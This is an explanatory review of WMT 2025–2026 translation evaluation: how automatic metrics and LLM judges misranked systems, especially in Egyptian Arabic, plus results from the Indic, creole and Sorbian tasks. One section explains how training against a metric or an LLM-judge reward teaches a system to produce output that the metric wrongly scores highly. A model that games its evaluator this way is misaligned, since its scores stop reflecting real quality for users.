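For most languages, the automatic score in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combines two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A), two learned metrics (MetricX and XCOMET) and the quality estimation model CometKiwi. Only MetricX and XCOMET use a reference translation. The organisers included both kinds of score because those that use a reference are more accurate than the others when the reference is good, but are distorted when it is poor.

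A system's score on each metric is its average over all paragraphs. The scales differ (MetricX gives negative numbers, CometKiwi numbers between 0 and 1), so the organisers rescale every metric:

z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

Here x is the system's score, and the other three values come from all the systems in that language. The organisers call this median-interpercentile scaling. If they divided by the full range from best to worst, one broken system could stretch the scale so far that the rest looked almost equal. They then average the five z values with equal weight, and convert the averages so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N:

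AutoRank = 1 + (N − 1) · (z of best system − z) / (z of best system − z of worst system)

AutoRank keeps the distances between systems, so it isn't an ordinary rank. GPT-4.1 placed tenth for Egyptian Arabic with an AutoRank of 6.5. The table below compares it with the top system, Shy-hunyuan-MT. The scaled values are calculated from the published scores of all 37 systems.

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, scaled | GPT-4.1, scaled |
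|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.8 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 78.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.1 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| AutoRank | | | 1.0 | 6.5 |

### The reversal in Egyptian Arabic

The human judges gave GPT-4.1 77.0 points. They gave less than 5 to Shy-hunyuan-MT and to the next three systems on the automatic list, Wenyiil, Algharb and GemTrans. Judges gave scores this low to output in Modern Standard Arabic, so the metrics had apparently given high scores to good translations into the wrong variety of Arabic.

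The error came from the three trained metrics. Both LLM judges ranked GPT-4.1 above Shy-hunyuan-MT, and the five systems that GPT-4.1 rated highest (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Command A and DeepSeek-V3) were also the five machine systems that people rated highest, though in a different order. All five scores had equal weight, so the trained metrics outweighed the LLM judges. But the LLM judges only partly detected the problem. GPT-4.1 gave a score of 75, which means a decent translation with some flaws, to output that native speakers considered useless for the task.

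AutoRank also affected which systems received human scores. IRB-MT, which is Gemma 3 12B with special prompts, ranked 22nd on the automatic list. Human judges scored it only because WMT reserves places for small open systems, and they ranked it sixth among the machines. Llama 4 Maverick and the larger Gemma 3 27B had similar AutoRanks but no reserved place, so the judges did not score their Egyptian Arabic translations.

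### Agreement with human judges, language by language

WMT runs a separate task to evaluate the metrics themselves. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 scoring systems with the human judgments from the general task. They used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric ranks translation systems. For every pair of systems, it compares the metric's scores with the human scores on which system is better and how certain the difference is. A metric gets full credit when its scores match the human scores on both points, and none when they give the opposite ranking with high certainty. The average runs from 0 to 1, and an uninformative metric should score near 0.5.

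The next table shows this accuracy for five languages. COMET-22 is an older learned metric that uses a reference. The CometKiwi here is a 2022 version, smaller than the one in AutoRank. The last row is a control that predicts a score from the source text alone.

| Score | Icelandic | Bhojpuri | Egyptian Arabic | Russian | Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | no reference |
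| COMET-22 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 | no reference |
| CometKiwi | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Control (source only) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

CometKiwi's 0.14 in Egyptian Arabic is much worse than guessing, and means it ranked the systems almost in reverse order. chrF, which only counts the character strings that a translation shares with the reference, did nearly as well as GPT-4.1. The translator had written the reference in Egyptian Arabic, so output in Egyptian probably shared more of its words and endings.

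Icelandic was much easier to score automatically, even though the translations were often poor, so a shortage of text doesn't by itself make a language hard to score. Icelandic has one standard written form and no close relative that a system might produce by mistake. It had also appeared in earlier WMT tasks, whose human scores provide training data for learned metrics, while Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic were new in 2025.

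Russian shows the risk of relying on chrF. The language has plenty of text, but its human translation was one of the weakest, and chrF dropped to about the level of the control.

In Maasai, even GPT-4.1 was barely better than the control. The human scores for Maasai are so inconsistent that a perfect metric might not have matched them closely either, so 0.61 is weak evidence about GPT-4.1's knowledge of the language.

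The results differ for single paragraphs, which matter more to someone with one document to translate. For each source paragraph, Lavie and colleagues counted how often a metric ranked two translations in the same order as the judge, or correctly scored them as equal. Averaged over the 14 language pairs with references, the simplest metrics came first. YiSi-1, which compares word meanings in the output and the reference, scored 0.56 and chrF 0.55, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 and Claude 4 0.35. Lavie and colleagues had not expected this, because trained metrics had led in recent years. They suggest that the harder texts, longer passages and wider range of languages may be responsible, but they haven't established the cause.

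In Egyptian Arabic, 32 of the 45 metrics scored 0.37 on this measure. That is probably the score a metric gets when every pair counts as a tie, since the procedure sets the tie threshold that gives each metric its best result. In effect, those 32 metrics gave no useful information about which of two paragraphs was better.

A larger set of African languages gave similar results. The SSA-MTE challenge set contains nearly 13,000 human scores for translations in 11 language pairs, each combining English, French or Portuguese with a language of sub-Saharan Africa. According to Lavie and colleagues, most metrics had a rank correlation with these scores below 0.4. For Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was about 0.1. MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry, did about as well as chrF, an untrained metric from 2015.

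### When developers optimise for a metric

Egyptian Arabic was the extreme case, but Shy-hunyuan-MT did better on automatic scores than with human judges in almost every language. Kocmi and colleagues report in the general findings that it had the best AutoRank in every language pair except Bhojpuri, where it came 21st of 35, but that human judges placed it considerably lower than the top systems.

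Using a metric as a training target can inflate a system's scores. In reinforcement learning, the system translates a text, the metric scores the translation, and training adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. Over many rounds, the system learns to do whatever raises the score, which mostly means translating better but also includes producing output that the metric wrongly scores highly.

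A developer can get a similar effect without any training by generating many candidates and submitting the one with the best quality estimate. A variant called minimum Bayes risk decoding compares each candidate with all the others, as if those were references, and keeps the one with the highest average score. Suppose a system generates 100 equally good translations of a sentence, and a metric's scores scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 5 points. The system submits the translation with the highest score, which will on average be about 12 points too high, although the translation is no better than the other 99.

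Random errors like these inflate the score without harming the text. A consistent bias is worse. If a metric scores Standard Arabic above Egyptian, selecting translations with it removes the Egyptian candidates, and training on it teaches the system not to produce them.

Kocmi and colleagues warn in the preliminary ranking that some entrants optimised for the metrics in AutoRank, and that some used its LLM-judge prompt as a training reward. Combining five scores gives limited protection against this, because the learned metrics tend to give similar scores even when they are wrong.

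Lavie and colleagues estimated the effect of tuning on a metric by leaving out the systems that might have been tuned on one, which left mostly general LLMs and online services. Agreement with the judges rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for COMET-22 and from 0.61 to 0.70 for Polyic-3, a newer metric. It changed by less than 0.01 for chrF and GPT-4.1, which developers seldom use as tuning targets. The researchers advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

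But CometKiwi improved only from 0.53 to 0.55, so tuning can't be its main problem. A separate WMT task supports this. It tested popular LLMs on the same texts, without any of the teams' specialised translation systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, calculated AutoRank, where lower is better, for 20 LLMs. In Egyptian Arabic, the small model Aya Expanse 8B got 2.4, slightly better than Command A's 2.8, but human judges gave Aya Expanse 8B 2 points and Command A 74. The metrics didn't penalise the wrong variety of Arabic, and optimising for them would have made this existing fault worse.

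On the full list of 37 systems, Command A had ranked ahead of Aya Expanse 8B, with an AutoRank of 8.3 against 9.7. Their translations and raw scores were the same both times, but the order changed because the scaling depends on which other systems are included. Without Shy-hunyuan-MT and similar entries, the best trained-metric scores were lower, so the remaining differences on those metrics counted for more. Small gaps in AutoRank therefore mean little, even where the metrics work.

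### Metrics that ignore the target language

CometKiwi gives untranslated source text a low score, which is fairly reassuring, but that check covers only the crudest failure, averaged over many texts. It doesn't show how CometKiwi scores a fluent, accurate translation into the wrong language.

*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics on 18 news passages that were meant to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. Each passage had two faulty translations, one entirely in English and one that mixed English and Chinese in a way a bilingual reader could follow. CometKiwi and UvA-MT's metric, which is based on Gemma 3 12B, each scored the all-English version higher for 17 of the 18 passages, and MetricX-25 did so for 16. The older reference-based metrics always scored the mixed version higher because it shared some Chinese with the reference.

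A reader of Chinese who knows no English can use part of the mixed text but none of the other, though people could disagree about which is worse. The test is also very small, with only 18 passages in one language pair.

Another of their tests is more relevant to the problem with Egyptian Arabic. They took 20 sentences translated from Czech into English and made British and American versions that differed only in spelling. They then submitted the set three times, labelling the target language as English, British English or American English. The label did not change which version any metric favoured. British and American spelling differ much less than Egyptian and Standard Arabic do, and Knowles and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. But if a metric makes no use of the regional label, it can detect that a text is in the wrong variety only by comparing it with a reference.

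The same study found that some metrics score very bad output too high. The researchers saved a Japanese-to-Chinese system at six points early in its training, when it still produced repetitive nonsense or mediocre translations. UvA-MT's metric scored the worst of these versions about as high as good WMT entries, and MetricX-25 gave mid-range scores to empty translations. Developers usually test metrics on strong systems, so such faults can go unnoticed until someone uses the metric on a language where most output is weak.

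#### Finding the worst translations

Lavie and colleagues also checked whether metrics could at least flag disasters, which they defined as translations with fewer than 10 ESA points. They chose the cut-off that worked best for each metric. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of disasters that are flagged. For comparison, the first row evaluates a second human judge in the same way.

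| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian (Cyrillic) | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human judge | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Control (source only) | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

The F1 scores for Egyptian Arabic overstate how well the metrics detect disastrous translations. About 60% of the translations were disasters, so flagging every translation would give an F1 of about 76%, the same as the control. No metric scored above 84%. In Icelandic, where bad translations tend to contain more ordinary errors, GPT-4.1 agreed with the first judge more often than the second judge did. Metrics fall behind people in the three languages where systems used the wrong language, variety or script. The gap would be wider in practice, because users have to choose the cut-off without knowing the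 human scores.

#### Serbian and the effect of script

chrF did so badly in Serbian because it treats a script error as a total failure. A Serbian sentence in Latin letters shares almost nothing with a Cyrillic reference except digits and punctuation, however good the translation is. The human judges were less consistent. They often gave such text well over 10 points, so many of chrF's flags counted as false alarms.

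In the multilingual instruction findings, Kocmi and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3's weak Serbian as a problem that AutoRank had not shown. Judges gave it 79 points in Cyrillic, compared with 92 for GPT-4.1. But the automatic scores did contain a hint. Among the 20 LLMs, DeepSeek-V3's AutoRank for Serbian worsened from 1.0 in Latin script to 4.5 in Cyrillic, and Command A's worsened from 5.5 to 10.1. Such a drop could come from using the wrong letters, from worse translation or from metrics that work less well in one script. Converting all output to a single script before scoring would help separate these causes.

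### Bhojpuri and Maasai, scored by overlap alone

The organisers relied on chrF++ alone for these two languages because the usual metrics were unproven in them. They considered the human references for both languages good enough to score against.

In Bhojpuri this was a sensible choice. Plain chrF agreed with the judges better than GPT-4.1 did, and far better than CometKiwi. But chrF++ gives little idea of how large the differences are:

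| System | chrF++ | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.6 | 82.8 |
| NLLB | 34.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.4 | 56 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 28.8 | 1.7 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT scored less than 6 points below NLLB on chrF++ but 74 points below it in the human evaluation. Lavie and colleagues describe the failed Bhojpuri output as a mixture of languages. If much of it was Hindi, that would explain the difference, because Hindi uses the same script and shares many words with Bhojpuri, so the output would overlap a fair amount with the reference even though speakers rejected it. Anyone who saw only the chrF++ scores would think Shy-hunyuan-MT was only somewhat weaker than NLLB, when its Bhojpuri output was useless.

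The judges gave the Maasai reference translation only 9.6 points, which casts doubt on some of the results that rely on it. GPT-4.1, for example, had an AutoRank of 19.0 among the 20 LLMs, almost the worst possible, and Kocmi and colleagues cite it as a leading model that drops sharply in a small language. The drop may be real, but the only evidence for it is that GPT-4.1's output had little in common with a translation that Maasai speakers rated very low.

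The judges of the Maasai translations marked very few errors per passage despite the low scores. Lavie and colleagues explain that the judges frequently highlighted the whole passage as one error, often because the system had made up text. The low error counts are therefore no sign of careless work, but this doesn't explain the poor agreement between the judges.

### LLMs as judges

Large general models are the most promising replacement for trained metrics because they can follow an instruction that names the language variety. In the multilingual instruction task, 12 LLMs scored translations from 0 to 100 using the same short prompt. Averaged over 16 language pairs, GPT-4.1 reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.83 and Claude 4 reached 0.82. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters got between 0.54 and 0.67.

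The judge model's size mattered most where the language variety was the main difficulty. In Egyptian Arabic, Command A got 0.74 and DeepSeek-V3 got 0.55. The five smallest models all got 0.34 or less, which means they too tended to rank the systems backwards. A model that writes Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian will probably also accept Standard Arabic from other systems. Researchers who choose a small open judge to save money or keep their tests repeatable run the greatest risk in these languages.

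Even the best LLM judges are too generous. In the same task, LLMs also rated summaries of product reviews, and GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks to almost all the summaries from several models. The 75 points it gave to failed Egyptian Arabic output fit that pattern. Such a judge can be useful for choosing between two systems but a poor guide to whether either is good enough to use.

WMT's choice of judges was also somewhat circular. Command A officially supports only 23 languages, but the organisers used it for 30 language pairs because its scores agreed with those of GPT-4.1 and the other metrics. Metrics can agree with one another and still be wrong, as most of them were in Egyptian Arabic.

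These results are from 2025, and newer models may well be better judges. The late-2026 comparison by Tencent's Hunyuan team relied on LLM judges throughout, including for Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, so its figures for those languages are reliable only if newer models do judge better.

### How much references and human judges help

The obvious remedy is to pay for a good reference translation. In Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, metrics that mainly compare the output with a reference were among the most accurate. Lavie and colleagues included this point in the title of their findings, as "References Still Help".

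Learned metrics don't always make good use of a reference translation, however. Google entered MetricX-25 in versions with and without a reference. On average, the reference raised the metric's agreement with the judges from 0.68 to 0.73. Agreement rose from 0.83 to 0.87 in Icelandic, but it fell from 0.34 to 0.32 in Egyptian Arabic and from 0.66 to 0.65 in Bhojpuri, even though the reference contained information about the variety.

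A poor reference translation can make automatic scores less accurate. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the human reference ranked first with three in which it ranked low: English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. Simple overlap metrics were about 0.15 less accurate on the second group, while several LLM judges that use no reference were up to 0.20 more accurate. Part of that gain must come from the languages, because LLMs handle Russian, Chinese and German well, and the first group includes Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic.

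Pooling 14 language pairs, Lavie and colleagues also find that a lead of 2.8 points in chrF, or 0.048 in CometKiwi, gives an 80% chance that human judges would see a significant difference too. The pooled figures hide the languages in which this rule fails. In Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT led GPT-4.1 by 0.124 on the larger version of CometKiwi, more than twice the 0.048 margin, but people preferred GPT-4.1 by over 70 points.

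Only human judging caught these failures, but it is expensive, and judges disagree. When Lavie and colleagues used a second judge to predict which translations the first had scored below 10, the F1 was 24% in Estonian and 13% in Russian, where such scores were rare. Judges can agree almost unanimously that a text is in the wrong kind of Arabic, yet seldom pick out the same bad paragraph in Russian. A small human sample is therefore most useful for checking whether the output is in the right language, variety and script, which the metrics handle worst. Speakers can judge this from a few paragraphs per system, far fewer than are needed to rank the good systems.

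## Competitions on Indian, creole and Sorbian languages

The general task compares finished systems, many of them from companies with enormous amounts of text. WMT also runs competitions on groups of small languages, in which the organisers provide a small set of translated sentences and teams build the best system they can. The results show what a small amount of data can achieve, and whether an LLM uses it better than an encoder-decoder system. They show little about commercial chatbots, because no team in the 2025 competitions entered one as its translator.

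### Seven languages of north-eastern India

The 2025 Indic task covered translation between English and seven languages of north-eastern India. *Findings of WMT 2025 shared task on Low-resource Indic Languages Translation* (Pakray, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from 17 teams. The training sentences came from sources such as the Bible, dictionaries, exam papers, blogs and newspapers. The test had 2,000 sentences per language, split evenly among entertainment, sport, health care, travel and politics. Systems translated half of them from English and half into English. Most teams named a main entry, and several used extra entries to test additional data.

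The table below shows the chrF score of the best main entry for each language. The third column shows whether the language was already covered by IndicTrans2 or NLLB, the two encoder-decoder models that teams most often started from.

| Language | Sentence pairs supplied | In IndicTrans2 or NLLB | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 54,000 | yes | 61.6 | 67.7 |
| Mizo | 50,000 | yes | 52.0 | 58.1 |
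| Manipuri | 23,687 | yes | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| Bodo | 15,215 | yes | 67.7 | 63.0 |
| Nyishi | 60,000 | no | 34.0 | 49.9 |
| Khasi | 26,000 | no | 40.0 | 31.3 |
| Kokborok | 2,269 | no | 18.6 | 23.6 |

Pakray and colleagues find that scores generally rise with the amount of data, and treat Bodo as a striking exception. They suggest that good data or good training made up for the small quantity. A simpler explanation is that the winning team, DoDS-IITPKD, adapted a model that could already translate Bodo, so the figure of 15,215 leaves out most of the data behind its score. IndicTrans2 was built for India's 22 officially recognised languages, including Bodo. All four languages that the older models cover did better than the other three, in both directions.

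The number of sentence pairs is a poor measure of how much text there is for each language. Nyishi has the most pairs, but its English sentences average fewer than six words, compared with 30 for Khasi.

The official ranking used BLEU, an older score that counts shared sequences of whole words. No system translating from English into Manipuri scored above 4.5 out of 100, while the best main entry in Khasi scored 14.2. The low Manipuri scores are at least partly due to the way BLEU counts. Manipuri words carry many endings, and when one ending is wrong, BLEU counts the whole word as wrong but chrF only a few characters. Manipuri scores slightly higher than Khasi on chrF, although scores in different languages are never strictly comparable.

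More data raised scores considerably in the languages that the older models did not cover. From English into Kokborok, the team ANVITA scored 18.6 with the organisers' data and 38.1 after adding web text and back-translations, which are training pairs made by machine-translating text in the target language. In Khasi, DoDS-IITPKD went from 40.0 to 47.4 with outside data. Only two teams submitted a main entry from English into Kokborok, so 18.6 may not be the best score possible with 2,269 sentence pairs.

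#### The one LLM entry

Only one team, DPKM, built its system on an LLM, a Llama 2 model with about 8 billion parameters. The team continued the model's training on untranslated text, then fine-tuned it on the task's sentence pairs. The system scored 35.5 in Bodo, about half the winner's score, and 5.6 in Kokborok. An encoder-decoder system from the University of the Basque Country, with only 22 million parameters, scored 46.9 and 20.1, though it used extra data from other languages.

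This is weak evidence about LLMs in general, because Llama 2 is a 2023 model trained overwhelmingly on English. In Bodo it also competed with a model that had already been trained on the language. The Kokborok result is stronger evidence, because no team had a model already trained on Kokborok, and the much smaller network still did better.

#### Scores that look wrong

One extra entry by the company Transsion scored 90.2 chrF from English into Khasi, where the next best system scored 47.4. Another of its entries scored 82.5 into Assamese, 21 points above the company's main entry. A chrF of 90 means that the output is almost identical to the reference translation. Even two professional translators working from the same text would rarely match each other that closely. Pakray and colleagues list these as the top results and don't explain them.

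The test sentences may have been in the system's training data, or the people who wrote the references may have started from an online translation service that the team had also used. The second explanation fits the Assamese results better, because the jump there occurred only when translating from English. Until someone checks, these scores are no evidence that machine translation into Khasi is nearly solved.

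Some of the lowest scores look equally doubtful. Samsung's team in Bangalore has identical results on all six measures for Manipuri to English and Khasi to English, possibly because one file was scored twice. Another team ran IndicTrans2 unchanged and scored 1.4 into Assamese, while adapted versions of the model scored about 58. A faulty file or the wrong script could explain this. Speakers of these languages could have spotted such problems in minutes, but the task had no human evaluation.

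#### The 2026 task

The next edition grew to ten languages and 24 teams, with the same five subjects. According to Machine Translate, the entries covered Nagamese and Tagin, among others. *Findings of WMT 2026 shared task on Low-resource Indic Languages Translation* (Pakray, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams now used the strongest LLMs with retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant material, such as similar sentences with their translations, and adds it to the prompt. Even so, the paper reports a "persistent performance cliff" in the languages with the least data.

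They also conclude that systems translate into English fairly readily but struggle to translate into the Indic languages. That is plausible, because the underlying models learned from far more English. But overlap scores can't establish it, since the scores for the two directions count matches in different languages. In 2025, the best main entries for Bodo and Khasi had higher chrF scores translating from English than into it. The 2026 organisers added two learned metrics, COMET and BERTScore, which have weaknesses in languages their training didn't cover.

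### Creole languages

A creole is a language that grew out of close contact between speakers of several languages. Most creoles take most of their vocabulary from one of these languages, often French, English or Portuguese. More than 180 million people speak a creole. *Findings of the First Shared Task for Creole Language Machine Translation* (Robinson, Bizon Monroc and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition open to the 41 creoles in Kreyòl-MT, a collection of translated text, and to some others. Four of the five teams entered translation systems. No two teams chose the same language pair, so the organisers could compare each system only with existing models.

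In one track, teams could use only the Kreyòl-MT training data and the encoder-decoder model that its creators had trained on it. Two teams tried to improve that model for a single language by training it further on that language's part of the data. From Seychellois Creole into English, the best version scored 59.0 on chrF++, against 57.7 for the original. From Martinican Creole into French, the score fell from 50.4 to 49.1. The version that came first here had come last in the Seychellois team's own test, so the differences are probably noise. Robinson and colleagues conclude that new data or other pretrained models are more promising than further training on old data.

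#### An LLM for Mauritian Creole

The other track allowed outside data and models. The KozKreolMRU team trained Llama 3.1 8B further on half a million tokens of Mauritian Creole. It then fine-tuned the model on about 40,000 translated lines and some 5,000 synthetic ones made with Claude, and finally on new human translations of FLORES, a standard test collection. The table below compares it with the Kreyòl-MT model.

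| Test text | Llama, into English | Rival, into English | Llama, from English | Rival, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test (chrF++) | 46.7 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| FLORES (chrF) | 67.7 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 49.1 |
| Newspaper (chrF) | 70.2 | 50.8 | 68.9 | 46.2 |

The LLM easily beat its rival on the two test sets its own team had made, but on the official test it tied in one direction and lost in the other. Each system did best on text from the same sources as its training data. The official test sentences came from the collection used to train the rival, while the LLM was trained on other sentences from FLORES. The newspaper result is harder to attribute to such overlap, but that test has only 102 sentences. Someone choosing a system for Mauritian Creole would need to test both on the kind of text they want to translate.

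#### How leaked test data changed the results

Another team, EdinHelsOW, worked on seven creoles related to Portuguese. It fine-tuned NLLB and other encoder-decoder models, then merged their parameters. Asking an LLM to correct the output using a bilingual word list usually didn't help.

The team's baseline was a second version of the Kreyòl-MT model, which its creators had trained on both private and public data. They had split the two collections into training and test sets separately, and some sentences were in the training set of one and the test set of the other. The baseline had therefore been trained on some of the official test sentences, and so had the team's systems that started from it.

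Robinson and colleagues repeated the evaluation with sentences that were in neither training set. The table below gives the chrF++ scores for translation into English.

| Source language | Baseline, leaked test | Baseline, clean test | EdinHelsOW, leaked test | EdinHelsOW, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Verdean Creole | 93.7 | 56.5 | 93.4 | 61.0 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 87.7 | 43.0 | 81.0 | 51.0 |
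| Sãotomense | 82.8 | 37.2 | 82.0 | 39.2 |
| Papiamento | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.3 | 66.6 |

The leak inflated the scores by up to about 46 points and put the wrong system first in three of the four languages. In Papiamento the order changed the other way, by about a point. The clean test is an imperfect replacement because it contains different sentences, some of which the collection's creators had thrown out as too noisy. It has only 23 sentences for Guinea-Bissau Creole, so one bad translation can noticeably change the average.

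#### Bibles and textbooks

Much of the available creole text is religious. EdinHelsOW added Bible translations and issues of *The Watchtower*, the magazine of the Jehovah's Witnesses, and the organisers offered texts from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. A model trained on these texts may do well on a test of similar text but still lack the words for a bus timetable or a vaccination appointment.

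A single new book can make a large difference. *JHU WMT 2025 CreoleMT System Description* (Robinson, 2025) contributed 5,530 translated lines of Belizean Kriol from a textbook. This increased the public supply by 2,300%, implying that only about 240 lines existed before. For French Guianese Creole, 879 lines came from the Bible and 792 from fables. Fine-tuning on the new data raised chrF++ by 3 to 33 points, but the test lines came from the same works as the training lines. The gains show that the model learned the vocabulary and style of those works, and may be smaller on other texts.

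For the second edition, WMT (2026) barred the existing Kreyòl-MT and CreoleM2M models and required each team to report what share of the test sentences was in its training data. It encouraged teams to try LLMs, which few people had tested on creoles. The organisers also added a contest in identifying which creole a text is in, because anyone who collects creole text from the web has to sort it by language first. Machine Translate's list of entries includes systems for Haitian Creole and Pacific creoles, and a study of Réunion Creole that accounts for leaked data and variant spellings.

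### Small LLMs for Sorbian

Upper Sorbian has about 30,000 native speakers in eastern Germany, and Lower Sorbian has about 7,000. Both are Slavic languages related to Czech and Polish. They have far more training data than Kokborok or most creoles, because the Witaj language centre, which works to preserve Sorbian, has supplied WMT with sentences for several years. In 2025 there were 187,270 sentence pairs for German and Upper Sorbian, and 171,964 for German and Lower Sorbian.

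*Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task LLMs with Limited Resources* (Okabe, Dementieva and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which every team had to start from a Qwen 2.5 model with at most 3 billion parameters. The same model had to translate German into Sorbian and answer multiple-choice questions in Sorbian. The just over 200 questions per language came from language exams and ranged from true-or-false exercises for beginners to advanced ones with up to 16 possible answers.

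Teams earned points for their rank in each of the two tasks, with 4 for first place, and the organisers added up the points. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation and the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each system earned as many points in one language as in the other.

| System | Upper Sorbian translation | Upper Sorbian questions | Lower Sorbian translation | Lower Sorbian questions | Points |
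|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TartuNLP (3B) | 86.3 | 58.1 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 8 |
| NRC (1.5B) | 87.2 | 29.0 | 78.2 | 32.2 | 5 |
| SDKM (3B) | 75.7 | 55.2 | 64.3 | 51.7 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5, unchanged (3B) | 13.9 | 42.9 | 12.2 | 45.9 | 3 |

Points based on rank hide large differences between systems. NRC and SDKM tied with 5 points each, although NRC scored more than 11 points higher in translation and far lower on the questions.

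#### Whether translation training did harm

The team from Canada's National Research Council (NRC) concentrated on translation. In *NRC Systems for the WMT2025-LRSL Shared Task*, Larkin, Lo and Knowles (2025) acknowledge that their systems did poorly on the questions. Their model answered fewer correctly than the unchanged Qwen, and got about half of the beginners' questions right, as guessing would on true-or-false exercises. Okabe and colleagues conclude that training only for translation damages a model's other abilities.

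NRC's model was half the size of the unchanged one, so some of the gap may come from size. A fair test would compare the same 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training. Damage from fine-tuning is still a likely explanation, since training on a single task often weakens performance on others.

*TartuNLP at WMT25 LLMs with Limited Resources for Slavic Languages Shared Task* (Purason and Fishel, 2025) shows that the harm is avoidable. The team combined Sorbian text, translations and general instructions in several other languages in one round of training. Their model translated almost as well as NRC's, and its accuracy on the questions was 12 to 15 percentage points higher than the unchanged Qwen's. It did best on the beginners' questions, answering 87% correctly in Upper Sorbian, but only 38% at the upper intermediate level.

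#### Comparison with an encoder-decoder system

Sorbian speakers already have a free online translator, sotra, which the Witaj centre has developed since 2019. It uses encoder-decoder models with about 56 million parameters. Okabe and colleagues ran its full version on the same test, where it scored 81.5 in Upper Sorbian and 77.4 in Lower Sorbian. The two best LLMs beat it, but by less than a point in Lower Sorbian.

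The LLMs had more recent and more plentiful training data, so the result doesn't show that their design is better. They are also slower to run and at least 25 times as large. When the researchers compressed TartuNLP's model to about 4 bits per parameter, it scored slightly lower than the compressed version of sotra in Lower Sorbian. A small language centre running a public website on a tight budget could reasonably keep its old system.

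Across the three competitions, LLMs lost to encoder-decoder systems in Kokborok and Bodo, had mixed results in Mauritian Creole and won in Sorbian. The amount of translated text supplied or used for training increased in the same order, from about 2,000 pairs to more than 170,000. A small LLM may need a fair amount of text before its other strengths count, but most languages had only one or two LLM teams and the base model differed each time, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

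#### What Sorbian readers thought

One native speaker of each language ranked the four systems' translations of 60 sentences. The Upper Sorbian speaker put TartuNLP first slightly more often than NRC, although NRC did better on chrF++. The speaker's full ranking matched the chrF++ ranking for 27 sentences in Upper Sorbian but only three in Lower Sorbian, where the speaker had given many ties.

The Lower Sorbian reader's comments are more informative than the ranks. The reader found even the best system's output unsatisfactory overall, despite its chrF++ score of 78. The test sentences came from the same kinds of text as the training data, which makes a high score easier to reach. A system can evidently get a score that would be excellent in the Indic task and still produce translations that a native speaker wouldn't accept.

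The Sorbian test also consisted of single sentences. The same competition had a Ukrainian part that used the long paragraphs of the general task. Its only entrant, SDKM, had trained a 3-billion-parameter model mostly on single sentences, and the model scored 3.0 when translating from English. Its output was often closer to a short summary than a translation. This happened even though Ukrainian has far more text than Sorbian, so a good score on Sorbian sentences does not guarantee that a system can translate a whole Sorbian letter or news story.

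For the next edition, WMT (2026) required entrants to start from Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters, and added spelling correction, grammar correction and mathematics. One model had to handle both Sorbian languages and translate in six directions, including between the two. All five tasks counted equally, which made it harder to win with a model that only translates. One entrant trained its system on two consumer graphics cards, according to its paper's title in Machine Translate's programme.

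### New test sets and the languages without one

A team can't measure progress in a language that has no test set. The Open Language Data Initiative helps speakers and researchers create test sets, and runs a yearly WMT task to collect them. Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data*, invited additions to three shared collections. FLORES+ has about 2,000 test sentences in more than 200 languages, WMT24++ extends WMT's 2024 test to further languages, and OLDI-Seed provides a small set of sentences for training. Because the sentences are the same in every language, a new translation lets researchers test translation between that language and all the others.

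The papers WMT lists for 2025 added Ladin to FLORES+, six written forms of Romansh to WMT24++, and training data for Kyrgyz. SMOL, a separate collection, offers professional translations for 115 languages. In 2026, contributors added Chakma (spoken in Bangladesh and India), Savoyard (from the French Alps) and three languages of Mozambique. Others provided data for Chechen and Tigre, a language of Eritrea. Two of the 2025 papers corrected or improved existing translations into Tamazight and Norwegian, so earlier scores in those languages are based partly on faulty references.

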